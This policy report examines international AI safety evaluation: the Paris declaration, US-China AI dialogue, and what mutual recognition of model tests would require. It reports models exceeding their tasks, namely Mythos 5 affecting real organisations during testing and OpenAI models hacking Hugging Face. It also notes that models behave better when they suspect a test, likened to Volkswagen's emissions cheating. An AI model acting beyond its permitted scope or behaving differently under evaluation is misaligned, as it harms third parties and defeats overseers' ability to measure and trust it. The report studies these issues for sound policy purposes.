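The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and tools. They singled out the risks of misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of losing human control over AI. They acknowledged that the Network can help make methods and results comparable between countries. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository,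 which might hold testing protocols, benchmarks and results.

If the signatories carry this out, they would go beyond the Network's guide. Evaluators who follow the same advice can still write reports that are difficult to compare. In February, the Network had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be. But signatories may keep sensitive findings out of the repository, and the findings that matter most for security are the most likely to count as sensitive.

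The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch copy of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both list Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only in the Canadian copy. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

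The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are on the Dutch list. Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union itself are not, though three EU countries signed. Some of these may join later, because the declaration remains open.

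Britain's signature was a change of position. In September it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration that AI must remain under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). By 30 November Burnham was telling a parliamentary committee that countries urgently needed to unite behind that principle (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

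CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris text is too weak, and the text sets no shared limits on risk. The companies promised to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They made a weaker promise on outside testing, which is to support qualified independent evaluators where appropriate, in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

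That wording would allow American officials to test a model first while allies wait. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to support independent evaluation, but the US government has made no commitment and could ask them to hold back the next model, as it did in September.

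## Can the United States and China agree on AI safety tests while they restrict trade?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not on how to test models. The talks began while the United States was still tightening its chip controls, so trade restrictions did not prevent them. A bigger obstacle is that the tests both governments have the most reason to want, those for hacking and biological weapons, would also reveal the most to a rival.

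### Three summits

When President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the White House account of the visit concentrated on economic ties. The leaders also discussed working together on shared safety standards but reached no agreement, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Reports on the two later summits describe no progress on shared standards.

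US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two presidents agreed to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The new talks were the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

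The two countries took four months to begin talks on AI. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

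Xi then visited Washington. According to the White House fact sheet, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both governments announced the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the American fact sheet does not define "incident" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

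The missing definition matters because an accident with an AI model can look like an attack. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, the model went beyond its task and affected real organisations. If one of them had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American cyberattack, and a quick message could have cleared up the mistake. The channel would help only if it covered accidents during testing. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers around the world. If the channel had covered only threats to national security, Washington might not have had to report the hack.

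The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the September dialogue by the November deadline.

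| Summit | Outcome on AI risk | Outcome on testing | Chip controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start talks | Shared safety standards discussed, no agreement | Not discussed, according to the US trade representative |
| Washington, September | Regular dialogue and incident channel | None announced | Xi wanted them loosened |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans to be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | None announced | Tightened shortly before the meeting |

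At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and only then set up a global alert system. The United States and China started with alerts, which require the least trust because a government can warn another of an accident without opening its laboratories to inspection or accepting limits.

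### Were chips part of the bargain?

No public evidence shows that either government has traded concessions on AI safety for concessions on chips. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) reports that the US trade representative said in May that the leaders had not discussed chip controls, although Beijing hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. In September, Xi's main requests included looser chip controls. In November, the two sides kept their trade truce and discussed tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of goods (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), but the US rule on rented computing power took effect the day the leaders met.

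Chips may also give Washington less bargaining power than they seem to. The US cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. In July a US trade official said that very few had arrived, and by September Chinese customs was blocking them, according to Stan. Beijing probably wouldn't open its AI laboratories to get more H200s when it is already turning them away. It might offer more for better chips or chipmaking equipment, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

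Trade and AI are still connected because Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry confirmed the first AI dialogue. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore stop the AI talks, even if nobody meant to link the two. The drug inspection agreement between the United States and the European Union was better protected because the inspection agencies ran it and benefited from it directly, whereas American and Chinese model testers have no such arrangement to defend.

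### The San Francisco Declaration

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains. *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains* (Alsaidi, 2026) and a State Department photo caption in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) list the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Early reports counted nine signatories because they left out Singapore, including *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times story.

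The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI less vulnerable. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and 25 had signed its founding text by August 2026 (ITIF (2026)). Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign the new declaration a week after the first ten signatories. It treats economic security as part of national security, and the initiative aims to coordinate export controls among its members.

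The declaration sets up five working groups, which cover innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chain coordination, supply chain security centres, and broader security and resilience. None covers model testing. But the signatories also promise to protect sensitive AI technology that would give an adversary a large military or intelligence advantage, which could include methods for bringing out a model's best hacking performance. Six of the ten signatories belong to the Network, so the promise could make some of its members more cautious about what they publish.

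China's foreign ministry responded that AI belongs to all of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that shutting China out would raise costs and deprive foreign companies of a large market. In July 2026, China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

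### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of AI and policy researchers, asked which kinds of safety research rivals could share with the least danger. They identified four risks:

- **More capable AI everywhere.** Some safety techniques also make models more useful. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both better behaved and better at its job.
- **A larger gain for the rival.** Joint work might give the other side knowledge or computing power that helps it catch up.
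- **Exposure of other secrets.** To estimate how much damage a hacking model could do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
- **An opening for sabotage.** A partner could hide a way in, called a backdoor, in software that both sides use.

They then judged four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
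| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may steer the text towards their own interests | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner may misuse it or tamper with it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing the same model together | Testers may reveal techniques, secrets or the model itself | Harder |

Verification is easier than evaluation because it checks a claim that someone has already made, while an evaluation is meant to discover something new. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other, but only with sensors of an agreed type and resolution. Each government therefore knew in advance roughly what the others could see. An evaluator can't give governments that assurance, because nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it.

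Protocols are easier to agree on because they mostly record what all sides already know. The paper warns that countries still use standard-setting to promote their own industries, but it describes Chinese misuse of the process as the exception. Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train AI for weapons. Sharing general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, probably reveals little.

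These are expert judgements, not measurements, and the paper does not cover how much cooperation in each area would help. The favourable view of verification also applies more to researching it than to using it. Two governments might work together on a way to count chips in a data centre and still refuse to admit each other's inspectors.

Rival countries have run joint tests before. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to agree on how to check a treaty that limited the size of such explosions. They needed to know how big each explosion was, which they could measure without seeing how the bomb worked. Joint AI tests would depend on whether evaluators can measure a dangerous ability without revealing how they measured it.

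### What a model test gives away

American and Chinese evaluators could agree on general methods, such as how to count attempts, report uncertainty, and check whether a model had seen the test questions during training, while revealing very little. Bucknall and colleagues consider basic research on the science of evaluation less likely to leak secrets than joint testing. The United States would also disclose nothing by discussing the Network's guide, which is already public.

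Sharing capability elicitation methods reveals more because methods that draw out a model's abilities in a test can also improve its performance in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. An institute that shared its best elicitation methods with a rival could help the rival improve its models in a similar way.

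Test results are harder to compare when institutes withhold their methods. An American institute might report that a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, while a Chinese institute reports that the same model solves 30. They could look for the cause by exchanging their tools, but neither would want to. It would be safer to report how much effort each made, such as the number of attempts, the computing budget and the hours staff spent improving the set-up. This would show whether one institute had tried much harder, though it would not explain the whole gap.

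Tests for biological or cyber danger reveal the most sensitive information. To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, specialists write questions about the steps that amateurs find hardest, so the questions identify those steps and the answers explain how to get past them. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical test gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress. A hacking test modelled on a real network would expose that network's weaknesses.

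Governments agree most on the dangers of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that these four concerns recur across political systems.

Loss of control may be the most promising subject for joint work, although it is also the most disputed of the four. The two countries could test the systems that monitor models for dangerous behaviour, which Bucknall and colleagues think is less risky to cooperate on than testing the models themselves. Tests for manipulation reveal fewer military secrets, but Washington and Beijing would disagree about what counts as manipulation.

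Joint testing of new models is the least realistic option. Washington briefly withheld unreleased American models even from Britain in 2026, so it is very unlikely to share them with China. American access to unreleased Chinese models matters less, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and American evaluators can test those without permission. Chinese testing therefore matters to the United States mainly before release. Developers cannot recall published weights, so competent Chinese testing beforehand also protects Americans.

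Technology might eventually allow more cooperation on testing. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments in which evaluators test a model without revealing the test questions to the other side. With such a system, a Chinese developer could run an American biological test on its own model, and neither side would have to reveal its secrets. Both governments would first have to trust the system, which could itself contain backdoors.

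### Similar rules without an agreement

Chinese and Western rules for testing AI have become more alike without negotiation. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published a framework with a separate tier for the most advanced systems. According to GCSP, this tier covers systems trained with around 10²⁶ computing operations. South Korea's rules and a bill that two American legislators drafted in June 2026 use similar figures.

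Requirements to test models before release have also spread. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, worked with the safety organisation Concordia on a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release. In 2024, 17 Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments published by a think tank under the industry ministry. The EU places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. In June, Trump signed an executive order that directs US agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release.

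These similarities are real, but countries would still need to agree on exact thresholds, test questions and pass marks. GCSP's article may emphasize agreement because it promotes a proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks. It suggests that countries could settle on a threshold somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would face extra scrutiny if they chose the bottom of that range, but not if they chose the top. Two countries that both require a test for biological danger may also use different questions and pass marks, so the same model could pass in one and fail in the other.

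Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, found similar priorities on a larger scale. The project, at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. The bodies shared goals such as accountability for decisions made by algorithms, data protection and help for workers, although the researchers had expected them to split along political lines. They pursued these goals in different ways. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, whereas the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC emphasises that officials keep the final say.

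Turbov concludes that governments should ask whether another country's rules give equivalent protection, even if the rules look different, much as the FDA came to do with European drug inspectors.

The Bennett School finding is weak evidence about agreement on model tests. The documents come from general forums, and it is far easier to agree that AI should be accountable than to agree on how to score a hacking test. The bodies are also not fully independent of one another. Turbov argues that they reached similar priorities separately because they face similar problems, but also notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which became a baseline. The United States and China both belong to the UN, the G20 and APEC, so some of the overlap between their documents probably comes from the same governments repeating the same phrases.

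Convergence also has a mixed effect on the chances of a formal agreement. In the earlier model, a country gives up less by joining a common standard that already resembles its own, but it also gains less, because its companies can meet both sets of rules with little extra work.

### The case against cooperation, and the case for it

Opponents of cooperation argue, first, that it would strengthen China. That argument is persuasive for elicitation methods, biological tests and unreleased models, but much weaker for rules on reporting results, because those rules are already public and don't make a model better at anything.

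A second objection is that talks make the other side look responsible. In Washington in September, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, in words close to those of speakers at the UN Security Council a day earlier. Roytburg observed that this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party on AI. Chinese state media and commentators also portrayed the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026). China can use a responsible image to win over countries that are choosing whose AI rules to follow.

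American officials also worry about keeping their freedom to act. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A common testing method wouldn't bind anyone, but officials may fear that a common limit on dangerous models would come next.

Trade restrictions do the most damage by making China suspicious. Washington already denies Chinese companies the best chips on security grounds, so Beijing may see an American proposal for strict safety tests as another way to hold them back. When the AI industry proposed slowing development, Beijing dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Security Council that countries must not use safety measures to deny others technology. An agreement limited to testing methods would avoid much of this suspicion, because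 a rule for counting attempts doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

Supporters of dialogue answer that it gives the United States information. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said that dialogue shows where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that it could help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may persuade an American audience, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

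The United States and China can both openly justify cooperating on AI safety tests by pointing to the dangers they share. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. An accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Similarly, sharing general methods for testing AI would make Americans safer if it helped Chinese evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities, and the methods contain few secrets.

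This makes the case for cooperation on methods stronger than the case against it. The main drawback is that talks give Beijing credibility, and Washington accepted most of that drawback when it agreed to a regular dialogue in September.

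## What would mutual recognition of AI model evaluations require?

No two governments seem to have agreed to accept each other's evaluations of AI models. Existing mutual recognition agreements on drugs and telecoms equipment suggest what a first agreement would need. Both sides would have to settle which models and dangers it covers and how to test for them. Each would want proof that the other's testing institute is competent, and ongoing checks in which both institutes test the same models and compare results. The agreement would also have to give the institutes access to the models, set rules on what they tell each other, and include a way to suspend it.

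Most of these exist in part. They are most complete for routine benchmark tests and least complete for tests of hacking and biological weapons capabilities, where a wrong result would do the most harm.

### The closest precedent

Governments already recognise one another's security evaluations of IT products. The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is a standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory checks the claim, and a certification body approves the laboratory's work. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a Japanese ministry can buy a firewall certified in Germany without a second evaluation.

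The arrangement reached 33 participants when Jordan and Belgium joined in December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some participants issue certificates, while others, including Jordan and Belgium, only accept them. India and Pakistan both take part. China has adopted the ISO/IEC text as a national standard and certifies products at home, but it is not a participant.

Common Criteria evaluations have seven levels, which describe how closely a laboratory examines a product, not how secure it is. At level 2, the laboratory tests the product and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At level 4, it also reads source code. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) used to recognise certificates up to level 4. Since September 2014, they have recognised them only up to level 2, with an optional check on how the maker fixes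 flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. Recognition can go further if the laboratory used a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and companies write together for one type of product.

The members lowered the limit because they wanted evaluations to be comparable, repeatable and affordable, aims they had set out in a 2012 vision statement. Each level specified how much a laboratory had to examine but left much to its judgement, so two laboratories could both award level 4 after quite different work. The profiles replaced some of that judgement with written tests. *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, an account by the consultancy Corsec of the conference where members announced the change, describes several difficult years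 of transition. The encyclopedia article *IEC 15408* records other complaints, including the lack of a permanently staffed body to monitor compliance.

A smaller group of European countries kept a higher limit among themselves. Their agreement, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), covered certificates up to level 4 for most products and higher levels for a few kinds, such as smart cards, in which some members had proven expertise.

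The wider arrangement also has a national security exception. A government considering a product to protect classified information may refuse to recognise its certificate, but the Common Criteria text allows this "in respect of that application only". A defence ministry can therefore insist on its own tests while the same country's tax office accepts the foreign certificate.

That exception would be hard to copy for AI. A firewall is a security risk mainly to the organisation that installs it, so a government can protect its secrets by being strict about its own purchases. But a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whoever uses it. Governments would want the exception to cover every use of such a model, which might leave few evaluations subject to mutual recognition.

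### Scope

An agreement would have to state which models it covers. The EU presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, while the top tier in China's framework starts at around 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall between the two. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House and leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government reviews in August 2026, but that officials do not plan to publish it, including its thresholds and the models it covers. Other governments can't sensibly rely on the reviews without knowing what they cover, though allies might see the framework in confidence.

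The agreement would also need a rule for new versions. A Common Criteria certificate applies to the version that the laboratory examined, and a company that changes its product has to show that the change does not matter or return for further evaluation. AI developers may retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards several times a year. Recognition would save little if every change voided the evaluation, but if no change did, a partner could be relying on tests of a model that nobody uses. The rule is harder to write because the Network has not settled how to test whole AI systems, and new software tools can make an unchanged model much more dangerous.

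A narrow scope makes recognition easier, as the Common Criteria members found. In the earlier model, a country that thinks foreign testers wrongly pass 4 products in 100 refuses their results. Without trusting the testers any more, the same country would accept results limited to abilities where the loss from a wrong pass is 20 instead of 50, because its net benefit would be 2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.7. Two allies might therefore begin with tests of accuracy in different languages and leave tests related to biological weapons for later.

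### A common method

The most developed written method is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to running automated benchmarks that the US standards institute released as a draft in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers setting an objective, running the tests and reporting the results.

Neither the draft nor the Network's guide covers what governments most want to know. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model than with, say, an internet search. An uplift study is the most direct test of questions such as whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen. NIST has started to fill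 this gap with a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027 ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI).

Average scores can also hide whether an agent performs consistently from one run to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew NIST's attention to research on this property, known as agent reliability. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks gets the same average score as one that solves every task half the time, but a defender would prepare for them differently.

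The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which has both American and Chinese members and first met in Beijing in 2018, has worked on more general standards. In 2025 it published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management. A certification body could use the latter to check whether a company has a process for managing risk. Neither document contains a test for dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat more demanding, since it requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real conditions. However, the reproducibility requirement does not specify which tests developers must run.

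In August 2026 NIST proposed a framework to help organisations build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits a hospital choosing a chatbot, but mutual recognition requires two institutes to measure the same thing. The Network's guide offers a sensible compromise, in which evaluators should always score answers in the same way but may vary the prompts and settings to get each model's best performance. That freedom is necessary, but it also means two careful institutes can get different results.

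National interests will affect the choice of method as well. NIST (2026) announced in February that its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network while supporting international approaches to evaluation. The Network's guide started from the American draft, so American preferences had some influence on it. Other members lose little by this as long as the method is sound.

### Proof of competence

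ISO/IEC 17025 is a general standard that accreditation bodies use to judge laboratories. To apply it to tests for hacking or biological danger, assessors would have to know what a competent evaluator does, and few people outside the institutes and the developers know this. Allied institutes would probably have to assess one another, as the EU and the FDA did with each other's drug inspectorates.

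Such an assessment could look at staff training, independence from developers and how an institute checks its own results. It should also look at containment. In August 2026, Britain's institute failed to keep a model away from real networks during a simulated hacking test, and an institute can be excellent at measuring abilities but poor at containment. One useful method comes from Common Criteria, whose members send experts to watch a new country's certification body at work before they recognise its certificates.

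Rivals find such cooperation much harder, but it has happened in financial auditing. China long refused to let American inspectors examine Chinese firms that audited companies listed in the United States, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Under a 2020 American law, the listed companies faced removal from American exchanges, and in 2022 Beijing gave the inspectors access. The United States had leverage because China wanted to keep those listings. It has no equivalent leverage over Chinese AI evaluators, because Chinese developers do not need American approval to publish a model.

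The EU has the most explicit legal route for foreign assessors. Under Article 39 of its AI Act, an assessment body in a non-EU country may do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent. Under Recital 127, in the Act's preamble, the Commission should "pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries". American law on AI has no provision that encourages such agreements as openly.

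Article 39 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, such as medical devices that contain AI or software that identifies people by their faces, and the makers of many of these systems may assess their own products. What an assessment body must show also depends on the procedure the Act assigns to the product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) aims to clarify this connection. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission can run evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and Article 39 does not let a foreign institute's evaluation replace the Commission's.

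### Auditors under the White House accord

American developers will soon have outside auditors, whose job differs from an evaluator's. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They set no date for the auditors to finish.

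An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works as designed even if the company's model can help design a pathogen. Foreign governments would find such a report useful but could not treat it as a model evaluation. They would also want to know what standard the auditor used and whether they could read the report. The accord sends audit reports to the company's own board. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

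Still, the accord could lead to audits worth recognising. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If the auditors adopt a common standard and an accreditation body checks them against it, a British or Japanese regulator could accept their findings on a company's controls and reserve its own staff for testing the model.

### Comparison rounds

Laboratories in established fields show that they are still competent through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends them identical samples and compares their results. The closest equivalent for AI safety institutes is the 2024 pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes called a "proof-of-concept". In July 2026 the American and British institutes also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation of the hacking ability of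 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Proficiency testing is stricter than a joint evaluation because each institute has to finish its own tests before it sees the others' results.

It also takes more tests than one might expect to show that two institutes agree. Suppose each runs 200 independent tasks on the same model, and one records a success rate of 60% while the other records 52%. The standard error of the difference is

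√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is the 8-point gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −2 to 18 points. Since it includes zero, the results do not show that the institutes measured different things. Since it extends well beyond 5, they don't show agreement within 5 points either. Officials could easily read "no significant difference" as agreement, when 200 tasks are simply too few to tell.

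A common test for agreement checks whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. That keeps the risk of wrongly declaring agreement to 5%. If the institutes truly do not differ and want an 80% chance of showing it, each needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.05² ≈ 1,700 tasks.

Here 0.56 is the average of the two scores, 1.645 reflects the 5% risk and 1.282 the 80% chance.

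The institutes need far fewer tasks to compare their results if both run the same ones, because neither can get an easier set by luck. The comparison then depends on how often their results differ on the same task.

| Design | Tasks needed to show agreement within 5 points |
| --- | --- |
| Different tasks | About 1,700 each |
| Same tasks, results differ on 20% of them | About 690 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 10% of them | About 340 |

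Using the same tasks also makes real differences easier to see. Suppose both institutes had run the same 200 tasks, and the model solved 28 of them only in the first institute's runs and 12 only in the second's. The scores could still be 60% and 52%, but the interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 14 points, enough to show that the two set-ups differed in some way. Better statistical methods help too. NIST analysed 22 leading models on three public benchmarks with a method that can account for some questions being harder than others. It often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

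The standard check in proficiency testing is too lenient here. It divides the gap between two results by their combined uncertainty and passes them if the answer is 1 or less. In the example, 8 / 9.7 is about 0.8, so both institutes pass. An institute that ran only 20 tasks would pass even more easily, because its uncertainty would be larger. A recognition agreement should therefore set in advance how large a gap is acceptable and how precise each result must be.

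### What more tasks cannot fix

If one institute gives the model better tools and raises its success rate from 52% to 60%, running thousands of tasks will measure the gap more precisely but won't close it. The same is true if a developer updates the model between the two tests, or if the institutes use different settings for randomness or computing time. Institutes can deal with versions and settings by recording them exactly. Elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform at its best, is harder to standardize because it depends on skill and has no obvious stopping point. An agreement could set a minimum number of staff hours and a minimum computing budget, and have the institutes swap set-ups when their scores differ by more than an agreed amount.

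Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and applied full pollution controls only then. EU countries recognised one another's approvals of new cars, so one country's approval allowed the cars to be sold in all of them. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the fraud, which came to light after researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads.

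An AI model can also behave better during tests than in ordinary use, even if its designers are honest. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models misbehaved less when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test. Two institutes' results could therefore agree within 5 points and both be wrong if their tasks looked artificial. Comparison rounds only check whether institutes' results are consistent, so evaluators also need realistic tests and evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use to find out whether those results are right.

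### Access to the model

An institute needs access to a model from its developer and, as Britain found in September 2026, the consent of the developer's government. In May the American government signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A recognition agreement would need Washington to promise not to stop the same companies from giving allies access.

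Any promise of access would have to describe that access in detail. An institute that can only query the public version of a model can test its safeguards but learns little about what the model could do without them. To measure that, it needs a version with the safeguards off, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Washington could reasonably want security conditions in return. A workable bargain might let the American centre test first and guarantee other institutes access after a fixed delay.

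Evaluators can test open-weight models without such a bargain. NIST has already published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and of two later models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### What to disclose

Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre, argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Public tests let outsiders find mistakes, and they make mutual recognition easier because each side can read what the other did. But some questions are too dangerous to publish, and public ones can end up in training data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that keeps its test data secret so that models are graded on data they have never seen. The programme starts with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches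 AI Model Evaluation Program*, so the secrecy is meant to keep scoring fair, not to protect against attackers.

Institutes could solve most of the problem by disclosing different things to different readers:

- **To everyone:** the purpose of the test, the number and type of tasks, the scoring rules, the settings, the effort spent on elicitation and the uncertainty.
- **To partner institutes:** transcripts of the model's runs and a sample of the tasks, under a promise of confidentiality.
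- **To nobody outside the institute:** the most dangerous biological questions and working methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

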